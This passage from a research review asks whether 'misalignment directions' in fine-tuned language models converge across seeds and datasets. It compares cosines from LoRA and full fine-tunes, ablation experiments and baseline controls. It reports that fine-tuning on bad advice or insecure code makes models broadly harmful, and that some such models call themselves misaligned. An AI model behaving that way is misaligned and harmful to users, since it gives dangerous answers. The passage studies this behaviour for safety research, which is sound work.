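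They trained rank-16 adapters for seven CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, on eight image-classification datasets with three seeds each. The 168 pairs that differed only in seed had a mean cosine of 0.424, compared with about 0.0003 for random updates of the same rank and length. Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, report the same mean and caution that a low cosine does not by itself show that two updates work independently.

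On CLIP, changing the dataset had a far larger effect than changing the seed. Adapters for different datasets on the same CLIP model had a mean cosine of only 0.014, although a third of those pairs used the same seed. The datasets range from handwritten digits to car models, so their gradients presumably had little in common. On Qwen3-4B, changing the seed had a larger effect than changing the loss, but the two losses shared most of their training text. Weight cosines can therefore reflect the training data even when they are well below 1.

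### From weights to predictions

The fullest record of what a seed changes comes from *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, in which Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) predict the brain activity of people watching the television series *Friends*. They feed the video, sound and transcript to the multimodal model Qwen3-Omni and take its activations after layer 32 of 48. A final linear layer, the readout, predicts the activity of 1,000 brain regions from these activations. Training adjusts the readout together with rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices of the first 32 layers.

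They trained this configuration with 15 seeds and compared all 105 pairs. Except for the weights, each entry in the table compares two seeds' changes from the original model.

| What the comparison covers | Mean agreement between seeds |
|---|---|
| Weight updates | 0.026 |
| Output of a single adapted module | 0.151 |
| Activations after one layer | 0.355 |
| Activations after sixteen layers | 0.595 |
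| Activations after layer 32, which the readout uses | 0.860 |
| Activations after the last layer | 0.74–0.82 |
| Predicted brain activity (a correlation) | 0.934 |

The same 15 runs would support opposite conclusions about convergence, depending on which row of the table you read. The weight updates were nearly perpendicular but substantial, with a largest stretching factor 0.6 to 0.8 times that of the original matrix. Ying and colleagues explain the low weight cosine as we did above, by noting that BA can only act on the directions that A covers, which are random and change little. They conclude that adapters should be compared by their activations.

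Their cosine of 0.026 is also the lowest of the three cosines between weight updates from different seeds. The next table lists each cosine next to r/m, where m is the input width of the matrices that read from the residual stream.

| Runs | r | m | r/m | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolich and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 32 | 2,560 | 0.0125 | 0.07–0.36 |
| Kawamoto and colleagues, CLIP | 16 | 768 | 0.021 | 0.424 |
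| Ying and colleagues, Qwen3-Omni | 16 | 2,048 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

All the measured values are higher than r/m, by factors of about 3 to 29, so r/m is a starting point but a poor predictor of the final cosine. The learning rate does not explain the differences between studies either. A higher learning rate raised the cosine within the Qwen3-4B runs, but the Qwen3-Omni runs used a rate twelve times the highest Qwen3-4B rate and ended with the lowest cosine. Three studies with different tasks and models are too few to determine what explains the differences.

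### Why agreement rises with depth

Cosine similarity rises from 0.026 for the weights to 0.151 for a module's output, as one would expect when real inputs replace random noise. After a full layer, the change combines the effects of four adapted matrices, and similarity reaches 0.355. The further rise over the next 31 layers is harder to explain.

A natural guess is that random differences average out. Each layer adds its own change to the residual stream. If every layer's change had a part common to all seeds and an independent random part, the common parts would add up in a line, while the random parts would partly cancel. After L layers, the agreement would be

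ρ_L = Lρ₁ / (Lρ₁ + 1 − ρ₁)

where ρ₁ is the agreement after one layer. (The formula is our reconstruction.) With ρ₁ = 0.355, it gives 0.81 after eight layers. Ying and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the first layer and obtained predictions of 0.82 to 0.87 for layer 8, depending on whether the activations belonged to sound, video or text. The observed values were only 0.43 to 0.54. By layer 16 the formula gives 0.90, against an observed 0.595.

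The guess is wrong because agreement rises much more slowly than it would if each layer added independent noise. At least two of its assumptions are doubtful. First, the random parts are unlikely to be independent, because each layer works on activations that earlier layers have changed in a seed-specific way, and it may pass on or enlarge that difference. Second, the common parts may not point in the same direction from layer to layer. If they were all perpendicular to one another, they would accumulate no faster than the noise, and agreement would stay at 0.355.

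Another explanation is that training corrects the differences between seeds near layer 32, where they start to affect the loss. The readout uses only the activations after that layer, so the loss depends only on those. Earlier layers can differ between seeds as long as later adapters, which train at the same time, compensate by layer 32. Agreement peaks at that layer, which fits this explanation. It then falls to between 0.74 and 0.82 over the 16 layers above, which had no adapters and no influence on the loss. This decline is also evidence against the idea that passing through more layers is enough to make activations more alike.

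This explanation is still our inference. A simple test would be to move the readout to layer 24 and check whether the peak moves with it. In related work, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) uses 100 prompts to compare language models retrained from different seeds. The models' residual streams were consistently more stable across seeds than the attention heads that write into them, so individual components can vary more than their combined result.

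If the explanation is right, it affects which layers researchers should measure. An ordinary language model's loss applies to the output of its last layer, but researchers often extract difference directions from the middle layers. Cross-seed cosines could be considerably lower there than near the output, even between runs that behave alike. In the brain study, the activation changes halfway to the readout had a cross-seed cosine of only about 0.6.

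### What remains seed-specific

At layer 32, the average change was 45% as long as the activations. Under the shared-direction model, an agreement of 0.860 means that each seed's own part is √0.14, or 37%, as long as the change, and about 17% as long as the activations. Ying and colleagues found that much of this part had no effect on the result. When they passed all the adapters through one common readout, each seed's deviation from the consensus was about a tenth the size of a prediction. That deviation had a correlation of −0.003 with the measured brain activity, so it contained essentially nothing useful.

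They also paired each adapter with a readout from another seed. The prediction score fell by 0.0012 when the readout had been trained alongside the other seed's adapter, and by 0.0024 when it had been refitted afterwards. They describe both losses as within the spread between seeds, but both exceed 0.00077, which they give elsewhere as the smallest difference that can separate two methods. Both losses are still small compared with the adapters' gain of 0.0356 over the original model. The readouts were nearly interchangeable, which would be impossible if each seed had encoded its information in unrelated directions.

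Two features of this study limit what it implies for emergent misalignment. First, every seed had the same target, a dense set of measurements with 1,000 values at each time step, which may constrain the activations more tightly than a few thousand harmful answers would. Second, all 15 runs succeeded about equally well (mean score 0.326, standard deviation 0.00024), whereas fine-tunes on insecure code can differ in whether broad misalignment appears at all.

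### Full fine-tuning

The argument about A does not apply to full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The runs start from the same weights and no random matrix filters the gradient, except where the researcher adds a new output layer. If two seeds give different first batches, the gradients differ, but both are estimates of the same G. The expected cosine after one step then depends on how noisy a batch gradient is, and it could be close to 1 with large batches. Later steps may still make the runs' weight updates less similar.

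No published study appears to report cross-seed cosines between activation shifts for fully fine-tuned language models, so the LoRA figures cannot be checked against full fine-tuning. The closest studies measure other quantities. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fully fine-tunes models with five seeds per task and measures how consistent the predictions are across all ten pairs. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) repeats the fine-tuning of a Llama model with three seeds and uses its internal activations, but reduces them to a bias score for each social group. These scores varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Activations could shift in different directions and still give similar scores, just as two vectors can have equal lengths and be at right angles.

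Researchers could fill part of the gap with less compute by giving several LoRA runs the same initial A and varying only the order of the data. If A causes most of the difference between seeds, the weight updates of these runs should have far higher cosines than those of ordinary seed pairs. If the cosines stayed low, data order would matter much more than the one-step argument suggests, and full fine-tuning would probably show a similar spread.

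## What the emergent misalignment studies measured

No study of emergent misalignment appears to report the cosine similarity between misalignment directions from runs that differ only in seed. The published cosines compare models trained on different data, usually with one run per dataset, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of the seed.

### The 2025 claim

The idea of a single shared direction goes back to a 2025 study by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and two colleagues. According to Li and colleagues, Soligo's team extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models by subtracting mean activations, and the cosines between directions from models trained on different harmful datasets were mostly above 0.8. Nadaf reports that the cosine exceeded 0.8 in all but four layers. Neither Li and colleagues nor Nadaf mention a second seed for any dataset.

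Soligo and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects behaviour. They ablated it, which means removing from an activation h the part that lies along the unit vector v:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Nadaf reports that this intervention reduced one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Haseeb and Tahir report that it also suppressed misalignment in fine-tunes other than the one that supplied the direction. This transfer is better evidence that the models share something than cosine similarity alone, because two models could have similar directions that have no effect on their behavior.

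Nadaf relays another result that is harder to reconcile with a single direction. A rank-one adapter can write to the residual stream in only one direction, because its B matrix has only one column. The cosine between such an adapter's update and the misalignment direction was 0.04, not much higher than for two random directions. Later layers presumably turn what the adapter writes into the direction that ablation removes.

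Much of the later work uses three datasets from a companion paper, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Turner, Soligo and colleagues: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Rao, Gong and colleagues report in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) that Claude or GPT-4o generated all three. The datasets therefore share a question-and-advice format and model-written text as well as harmful content. Any of these features could produce a high cosine between directions from models fine-tuned on two of the datasets. Zhang and colleagues built a dataset from the most downvoted human answers to chemistry questions, and it also made models broadly misaligned. A misalignment direction from one of those models would be a useful comparison.

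Soligo and colleagues followed up in 2026 with *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the paper found that training reaches the broadly misaligned solution much more easily than one confined to the training topic, as measured by efficiency and stability. This is a reason to expect convergence, since independent runs would tend towards the easier solution. But many different directions could be equally easy to reach, so a comparison between seeds is still needed.

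### Six datasets and one seed

Weckauff and colleagues give cosines for a wider range of harmful data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with rank-32 LoRA on the three advice datasets and on insecure code, legal advice and security advice. They trained one model per dataset, always with seed 0. Each model answered 350 questions, and a judge scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The misalignment direction is the mean activation on answers that scored 3 or more, minus the mean on the others. They computed it at every eighth layer and averaged the cosines over those layers.

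The directions of the three advice models had cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 with one another. The cosine between the legal and security directions was 0.81, and the medical direction had cosines of 0.70 to 0.72 with those two. Weckauff and colleagues give no baseline or interval for these values.

The common seed is one of two design features that could raise the cosines. All six adapters also had the same shape and settings, so they probably started from the same random matrix A. Starting from the same matrix inflates weight cosines, but no published study appears to measure how much it raises the cosine between misalignment directions.

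The second is that the harmful and harmless answers may answer different questions. Suppose all six models give harmful answers to questions about stereotypes more often than to questions about dangerous activities. Every model's direction would then contain the difference between these two topics, and that part would be similar in all six. Haseeb and Tahir avoid this problem by pairing a misaligned and an aligned answer to each prompt.

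Weckauff and colleagues showed each of the six models a description of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which it resembled more. The three advice models chose the misaligned system in 96 to 100% of trials. The insecure-code, legal and security models always chose the aligned one, although they too gave many harmful answers. Yet the medical model's direction for harmful answers was about as close to those of the legal and security models as to those of the other advice models. These directions therefore do not reflect the large difference in how the models describe themselves. The directions for self-assessment varied more, with cosines from 0.13 between the financial and insecure-code models to 0.89 between the legal and security models.

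### Shared heads and shared weight subspaces

Haseeb and Tahir trained one model per advice dataset, also with seed 0, and did not report cosines between the three misalignment directions. They looked for attention heads, which move information between tokens within a layer, and tested which ones push the model's activations towards its own misalignment direction. They copied the output of one fine-tuned head at a time into the original model and measured how far the activation at layer 23 moved towards that direction.

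Three of the 368 heads ranked among the top five for all three models. If each model's top five were drawn at random, the three models would share at least one head only about once in a thousand draws. Replacing each model's top five heads with the original versions reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance, from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports and from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir transplanted these heads' outputs from one model into another, they recovered 59% to 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for fixed misaligned answers.

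Fine-tuning on the three datasets evidently acts through some of the same parts of the network. However, all three models began with the same weights, and some heads may be well placed to influence layer 23 after any fine-tuning. Haseeb and Tahir say they have not established whether the heads recur across training seeds.

Other work looks for convergence in the weights. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Arturi and colleagues, *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, among the attempts to explain emergent misalignment from model internals. The meaning of an overlap between LoRA updates depends on whether the runs started from the same A. Nikolich and colleagues found that a new seed mainly changes an update's input directions, so an overlap in input subspaces could come mostly from a shared A. An overlap in output subspaces would be better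 evidence about the effect of the data. Li and colleagues' citation doesn't show whether Arturi and colleagues' runs started from the same A.

### Data outside the advice format

Li and colleagues tested the shared direction on insecure code, a different kind of data from the three advice datasets. In the original model's activations, the advice datasets lie close together and insecure code lies much farther away. The farther a test question lay from the average training prompt in these activations, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. If fine-tuning generalises this way, misalignment directions should be similar for similar datasets but could differ for dissimilar ones.

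They then extracted misalignment directions from fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Besides medical, financial and insecure-code data, they used a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, in which the assistant says it likes things such as out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical and aesthetic datasets as code, placing the same advice or preference inside a Python function. They list one full fine-tune for each combination of model and dataset, and the list doesn't include seeds.

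| Base model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine over layers | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical and aesthetic | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical and medical as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical and aesthetic as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

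Each range shows how the cosine between the same two models varies with depth. It is not a confidence interval, and a second pair of runs could fall outside it.

The three Qwen rows separate the effect of content from that of format. Changing the content from medical advice to harmless odd tastes, such as a liking for bad recorder music, while keeping the conversational format gave a cosine of 0.80. Keeping the medical content but changing the format to code gave 0.46, and changing both gave a negative cosine. In these models, format affected the direction more than subject matter or harmfulness did.

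Extraction noise could explain some of the fall from 0.80 to 0.46. Training on code-format data produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than training on the same content as advice. Fewer misaligned answers may make the extracted misalignment direction noisier, which would bring the cosine closer to zero. Noise explains the last row less well, because the cosine there was negative at every layer, although neighbouring layers share much of their content and so are not independent evidence.

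The directions may also differ because the models' answers differ in content. Zhang and colleagues observe that models fine-tuned on insecure code give more code-like answers to ordinary questions, as well as harmful answers. If code appears more often in the misaligned answers than in the aligned ones, the misalignment direction will partly be a direction for code. Its low cosine with the medical direction would then make the two models' representations of misalignment look more different than they are.

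### The ablation that raised misalignment

After measuring the cosines, Li and colleagues ran an ablation experiment on the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Without ablation, 4.48% of its answers were both misaligned and coherent. Ablating the model's own direction at layer 32 lowered the rate to 1.30%, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

Li and colleagues take the increase in misaligned answers as a challenge to convergence, and it does show that removing the insecure-code direction is not a remedy for the medical model. But the lack of similarity between the two directions does not by itself explain an increase. Their cosine is between −0.10 and 0.02, so removing the insecure-code direction leaves at least 99.5% of the medical direction's length. If the medical model's misalignment depended only on its own direction, the rate should have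 stayed near 4.48%. Instead, it more than tripled, which suggests that the removed direction carried something that had been limiting misaligned answers, or that removing it disrupted the model in some other way.

Ablating a random direction would help to separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues report no such control. Nadaf ran one on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Removing a random subspace from a misaligned model during generation changed the misalignment rate by less than 2% of its original value. This makes generic disruption less likely, although a control on one model is weak evidence about a particular direction in another.

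Li and colleagues also checked whether a misalignment direction predicts how harmful an answer will be. They made small changes to the eight standard questions, such as paraphrasing them or appending random tokens, and measured how far each change moved the activations along the direction. The rank correlation between this shift and the harmfulness of the answers ranged from −0.06 to 0.69 across six settings. Ablating the direction can therefore lower misalignment even if the direction does not reliably predict it from one prompt to the next.

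### Two medical models from different groups

The closest published figure to a cross-seed cosine is 0.853, from a draft that Hunter posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025. The draft compares steering vectors from six fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 0.853 is the cosine between the vectors from two models trained on bad medical advice. Different research groups trained those two models, using different infrastructure and training setups. Each of the six vectors came from a single run with a fixed seed.

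Hunter argues that this is better evidence of reproducibility than several seeds would be, because the vectors were similar even though the runs differed in more than their seed. The argument has some merit, since a pair that differed only in its seed would probably agree at least as closely if the other differences also matter. But 0.853 is one value from one pair, without an interval. The 0.147 shortfall from perfect similarity could come from the seed, the training setup, extraction noise or the choice of layer, since Hunter took each vector from the layer where it steered that model best. We also can't tell from this value whether another dataset would be equally reproducible.

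The other cosines in the draft are evidence against a single direction. The cosine was 0.746 between the financial and sports models, and 0.412 between a model trained on profane but otherwise helpful answers and one trained on malicious data. The medical model's cosine was −0.235 with the profanity model and −0.081 with the malicious one. Hunter groups the six vectors into three clusters and describes the similarities between clusters as near zero or negative.

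That grouping puts medical advice in a different cluster from financial and sports advice. Hunter's result therefore conflicts with those of Li and colleagues and of Weckauff and colleagues, who found cosines of 0.65 or more between models trained on these kinds of advice. The base model, the extraction method, the varying layers or the particular runs could explain the conflict. Hunter's draft is also inconsistent, because its introduction still describes a dominant shared component, while its results section rejects one.

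Hunter acknowledges that seeds might change the angles and guesses that the 100.2-degree angle between the medical cluster and the profanity and malicious cluster could vary from 85 to 115 degrees, which is a cosine range of 0.09 to −0.42. Checking this guess would require repeated runs with different seeds.

### Comparisons that hold the data fixed

A few studies hold the training data fixed, but they vary or measure something else. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They hoped to push training into a different solution that fit the financial data equally well but caused less broad misalignment. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest score difference among these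 pairs shrank as they evaluated more answers.

This result is evidence for convergence in behaviour, at least for one dataset. Zhang and colleagues say the runs may have reached the same minimum of the loss, or different minima that all produce emergent misalignment. Measuring the cosine similarity between the runs' misalignment directions would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but they compared the runs only by loss and alignment score.

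Rao and colleagues used cosines to follow a single run over time. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. With v_t for the vector in a rank-one adapter at step t, they computed

cos(v_{t+5} − v_t, v_{t−5} − v_t)

The value is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and 1 if it has reversed direction. Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition during training. Rao and colleagues saw a spike at about step 200 of the first phase but none in the later phases, and concluded that such signs do not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour. Even a spike in every run would not show that the runs turned in the same direction.

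Other studies compare different prompts within one model. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on answers that were acceptable in their own context, such as advice to share research data. The models then gave bad answers in related contexts, such as questions about the private data of app users. Fine-tuning had shifted the activations for both kinds of question in similar directions, which explains how the behaviour could spread. Bakman and colleagues repeated experiments with three seeds, but they computed cosines between domains, not between seeds.

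Nadaf also used three seeds to measure how often a fine-tuned model was misaligned, and found a rate of 27.7%, with a 95% interval from 21.3 to 34.6%. His measure of convergence instead compares the activation shifts of three published models, one for each advice dataset. It gave a sharing index of 0.90, against an empirical null of 0.11. Several groups therefore had repeated runs, or could have produced them with little compute, but did not report the cosine between them.

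### What a cross-dataset cosine implies about seeds

A high cosine between datasets still carries some information about seeds. Let C_a and C_b be the expected cross-seed cosines for two datasets, a and b. As the previous section explained, the expected cross-seed cosine for a dataset is the squared length of its average unit direction over all seeds. If the runs are independent, the expected cosine between a run on a and a run on b is the dot product of the two averages, which cannot exceed the product of their lengths. Hence

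expected cross-dataset cosine ≤ √(C_a · C_b)

We applied this inequality to the results ourselves. If the cosine of 0.77 between medical and financial data on Olmo is close to its expected value, the two cross-seed cosines must have a geometric mean of at least 0.77, and neither can be lower than 0.77², or 0.59. Under the same assumption, the cosine of 0.80 between medical and aesthetic data on Qwen gives a minimum cross-seed cosine of 0.64 for each dataset.

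The inequality does not apply to runs that share a seed in a way that makes their directions alike, so the cosines from Weckauff and colleagues are of little use here. The runs of Li and colleagues are better suited because full fine-tuning involves no random A, and putting two unrelated datasets in the same shuffled order gives the runs little in common. Their cosines are therefore indirect evidence that the same advice data would give a similar direction under another seed. However, each cosine comes from one pair of runs and may not be close to the expected value. The minimum also applies to the whole misalignment direction, including whatever the fine-tuned models inherited from the original model and any errors from using the same prompts.

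A low cosine between datasets, such as the −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code, is compatible with any level of agreement between seeds.

### What each side can still maintain

The case for a shared direction is good for datasets of advice and general conversation. Soligo and colleagues, Weckauff and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all found high cosines between directions from such datasets, using different models and somewhat different recipes. Hunter's small Llama models were the exception. The direction also affects behaviour. Even in Li and colleagues' experiment, ablating a model's own direction removed about 70% of its misalignment. Insecure code is arguably a poor test of a shared direction, because it often produces weak misalignment and may mix harmfulness with code format.

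The cosines near and below zero are too far from 0.8 to support the claim that every dataset that causes emergent misalignment leads to the same measured direction. That claim could still hold if the insecure-code and code-format directions turn out to be mostly noise or mostly a representation of code.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall misalignment rates could have very different rates of each kind. This result and the split in self-description that Weckauff and colleagues found make it doubtful that one direction could describe the whole change from fine-tuning, even where the cosines are high.

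Doubters cannot yet show that the data cause the low cosines. To show that insecure code has its own direction, they need two insecure-code runs whose directions are more similar to each other than either is to a medical run's direction. They need this comparison because Schreiber and Goldstein's results on insecure code differed between seeds for some models. Adding a second medical run and a second insecure-code run on Olmo would give a first answer.

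| Study | Vector and base model | Layers | Runs and seeds | Cosines | Baseline or interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues (2025), as later papers report it | Misalignment direction | Above 0.8 in all but four | Different datasets; later accounts mention no second seed | Mostly above 0.8 | None in later accounts |
| Hunter | Steering vector, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Best layer for each model | One run per model, fixed seed | 0.853 for two groups' medical models; −0.235 to 0.746 for the other pairs listed | No interval |
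| Weckauff and colleagues | Misalignment direction, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Every eighth, averaged | One per dataset, seed 0 for all | 0.65 to 0.81 among advice datasets | None |
| Nadaf | Activation shift, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 24 | One published model per dataset | Sharing index of 0.90, not a raw cosine | Null of 0.11 |
| Li and colleagues | Misalignment direction, Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B | All | One listed per dataset, no seed stated | −0.12 to 0.80 | Range over layers only |
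| Haseeb and Tahir | Misalignment direction, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 23 | One per dataset, seed 0 for all | None between models | Random heads, for the replacement test |

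## Which baselines a high cosine must beat

The emergent misalignment studies report most of their cosines without a baseline, so readers can only compare them with zero. That baseline is too low to show why two runs have similar difference directions. The cause could be that activations vary along few directions, that the model learned the same answer format in both runs, or that it learned to be harmful in both. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs comparison runs that differ from the tested runs only in the feature in question.

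### Random vectors

The weakest baseline is a pair of independent random vectors. If they have d entries, their cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.014 at a width of 5,120. A cosine of 0.1 is about seven standard deviations from zero, and nearly every value in this literature beats this baseline.

The formula assumes that the vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Activations are far from that. In many language models a few entries of the residual stream are much larger than the rest, and many of the others rise and fall together. Let λᵢ be the variance of the vectors along the i-th of d perpendicular axes, chosen so that variation along one axis is uncorrelated with variation along the others. If no single axis dominates, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 1/√d_eff, where

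d_eff = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If the variance is equal along every axis, d_eff equals d. If all the variance lies evenly along 50 axes, d_eff is 50 and the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.14, ten times the figure for evenly spread vectors. Vectors that also share a nonzero mean will have an average cosine above zero, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

Nadaf's measurements on the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct show that real activations easily beat the random baseline. In each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), he contrasted a reckless speaker with a cautious one and kept the four most important directions of the difference. The overlap between two domains, measured as an average squared cosine, was 0.513, which is 657 times the 0.00078 expected from random four-dimensional subspaces. But contrasts in writing style, such as formal against casual, overlapped across domains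 by 0.801, about a thousand times the random value, and contrasts in topic overlapped by 0.455. The ratio of 657 therefore doesn't show that recklessness has a special representation. Nadaf based that claim on a different comparison, in which the directions for recklessness overlapped with those for style by only 0.182.

### Matched random adapters

A stricter baseline uses untrained adapters with random entries. They should have the same rank as the trained adapters, sit in the same layers and change the weights by a similar amount. Their effects pass through the rest of the network, so the resulting activation shifts are concentrated in certain directions, unlike random vectors.

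Nadaf used random adapters as the baseline for three published fine-tunes on medical, financial and sports advice. His sharing index measures how closely the three models' activation shifts line up at a given layer, and he averaged it over 24 layers. Its chance level for evenly spread vectors is 1/√d, so its scale is roughly that of a cosine. Before computing the index, he removed the part of each shift that lay along the "common mode", a single direction that any pair of shifts would share. The index was 0.90 for the trained models. It averaged 0.11 for the random adapters, with 5% of their values above 0.14.

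The random value is eight times as high as 0.014. A likelier cause than the one Nadaf gives is that the activations are concentrated in relatively few directions. Vectors spread evenly over about 40 directions would have a typical cosine of 0.16, which was the random value before Nadaf removed the same direction from three shifts. He argues that this removal leaves remainders that are correlated even when the models share nothing, but it cannot be the main reason because the random value was even higher before it.

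Removing the common mode made almost no difference for the trained models (0.902 before and 0.896 after), so they had something in common other than what made the random adapters resemble one another. But random adapters have learned nothing, so comparing against them cannot show what any real fine-tune would share. All three trained models had learned the same advice format under the same published recipe, and a model trained on good advice would have learned much of this too. Nadaf's appendix describes the reference differently, as the shifts resampled to break the pairing between models, but that version includes no harmless fine-tune either.

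Weight updates from different seeds can also have a cosine several times the obvious baseline, r/m, without any overlap in subject matter. This baseline is the expected cosine when two adapters receive identical gradients through independent A matrices. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-8 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 150 Wikipedia articles. The weight updates for different articles had a mean cosine of 0.0066, nearly four times the baseline of 0.0018, and all 11,175 pairs were between 0.004 and 0.013. Pulici and colleagues infer that the A matrices had moved towards input directions that all the adapters use.

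### Harmless fine-tunes in the same format

The next baseline is a fine-tune on harmless data with the same question format, answer length and number of training steps. It measures the component that any fine-tune of this kind would produce.

No published study appears to report the cosine between the activation shift of a misaligned model and that of a matched harmless one. Other measurements suggest that it could be high. Nadaf trained adapters on two mixtures, one of four kinds of harmful data and one of four kinds of harmless data, with the same number of training tokens divided in the same way. He measured the log-probability that each model assigned to a fixed set of misaligned answers to other questions. The harmful mixture raised it by an average of 128.2 nats (natural-logarithm units) per answer, and the harmless mixture raised it by 115.2, or 90% as much. Yet a judge rated 26.9%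 of the harmful model's own answers as misaligned, compared with 1.0% for the harmless model.

The misaligned answers in that test were sampled from the three published fine-tunes, so part of the rise may reflect those models' style. Both mixtures also raised the log-probability of aligned answers from the same source, by 84 and 77 nats. Nadaf has not identified the cause, but a measure meant to track misalignment rose almost as much in a model that was nearly always aligned.

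He found something similar at the first training step. He took the gradient of the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers and computed its cosine with the first optimizer step on each of several datasets. The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code, several thousand times the 0.000003 for a random direction, but it was even higher for ordinary harmless chat, at 0.0233. Comparing insecure code only with the random direction would have wrongly suggested that its first step was specifically directed toward misalignment.

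The common component is easy to identify in the Wikipedia adapters. When Pulici and colleagues put an article in the prompt and asked questions about it, an adapter trained on a different article achieved 82% of the improvement from the article's own adapter. When the model had to fill in facts without seeing the article, the other adapter achieved only 2%, with an interval that included zero. All the adapters had learned to extract answers from a text, and this skill accounted for most of the 82%. Two runs on the same article could resemble each other because both learned this skill.

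A good control should match the harmful data in everything but harm. For bad medical advice, the natural choice is good medical advice on the same kinds of questions. Matching the number of examples is not enough if the answers differ in length. In Nadaf's data, the average code answer had 108 tokens and the average financial answer had 44, so he matched total tokens. He could not find suitable harmless counterparts for financial and sports advice and used technical questions and answers instead, so his control did not match the format and topic exactly.

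Another baseline for the misalignment direction requires no training. A researcher can run the original model on the same misaligned and aligned answers and compute its direction in the same way. If that direction has a cosine of 0.95 with each seed's direction, a cross-seed cosine of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, could come entirely from the original model.

### Harmful fine-tunes on other data

The strictest baseline is a fine-tune on different harmful data. If two medical runs are no more alike than a medical run and a financial one, the choice of harmful dataset has no measurable effect on the direction. That result is consistent with convergence, and if both cosines also exceed those of the harmless controls, it would suggest that harmful training leads to one direction regardless of topic.

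The right baseline depends on the claim. To show that harmful fine-tunes share a direction, the cosine must be higher than for the harmless controls. To show that medical data have a reproducible direction of their own, it must also be higher than for the other harmful datasets. The absolute size of the cosine is a poor guide. The cosines between the Wikipedia adapters all lay within 0.01 of each other, yet on average 71% of the six adapters with the closest updates to a given adapter came from the same subject area, compared with 16% by chance.

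| Baseline | Published value | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of width 5,120 | 0.014 | Chance, if all directions are equally likely |
| Matched random adapters | 0.11 on Nadaf's index; 0.16 before removal of the common mode | The adapter's shape and the concentration of activations |
| Harmless fine-tunes in the same format | Apparently none for activation shifts | The common component |
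| Harmful fine-tunes on other data | 0.65 to 0.81 among the advice datasets of Weckauff and colleagues | Harmfulness in general, along with the common component |

### Two cases with the same raw cosine

The following example, with our own numbers and formulas, shows how much the common component can matter. Suppose each run's difference direction has three perpendicular parts whose squared lengths add up to 1: the common component, what every run learned from the harmful data, and noise that differs from run to run. The cosine between two seeds is then the sum of the first two squared lengths, because only those parts are the same in both runs.

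| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common component | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Specific to the harmful data | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Noise | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Raw cross-seed cosine | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cosine after removing the common component | 0.625 | 0.25 |

After the common component is removed, the cosine is the squared length of the specific part divided by the total squared length that remains. This gives 0.25/(0.25 + 0.15) = 0.625 in case 1 and 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25 in case 2. Without this step, two studies could both report a cosine of 0.85 even though the harmful data contributed five times as much squared length in one as in the other.

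The seeds may have learned the same things despite the lower value. If all the noise comes from extraction, the specific part is identical across seeds in both cases, but in case 2 it is too small to measure well. The researcher should therefore split the prompts into halves and recompute the reliability after the removal. In case 2 the reliability would fall from 0.85 to 0.25, and dividing the cosine, also 0.25, by this reliability would give 1.

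Harmless control runs make it possible to estimate the size of the common component. Let H be the average cosine between a harmful run and a harmless one, and B the average cosine between harmless runs on different data. If the common component is all that these pairs share, its squared length in the harmful runs is

c = H² / B

and the cross-seed cosine without it is

(raw cosine − c) / (1 − c)

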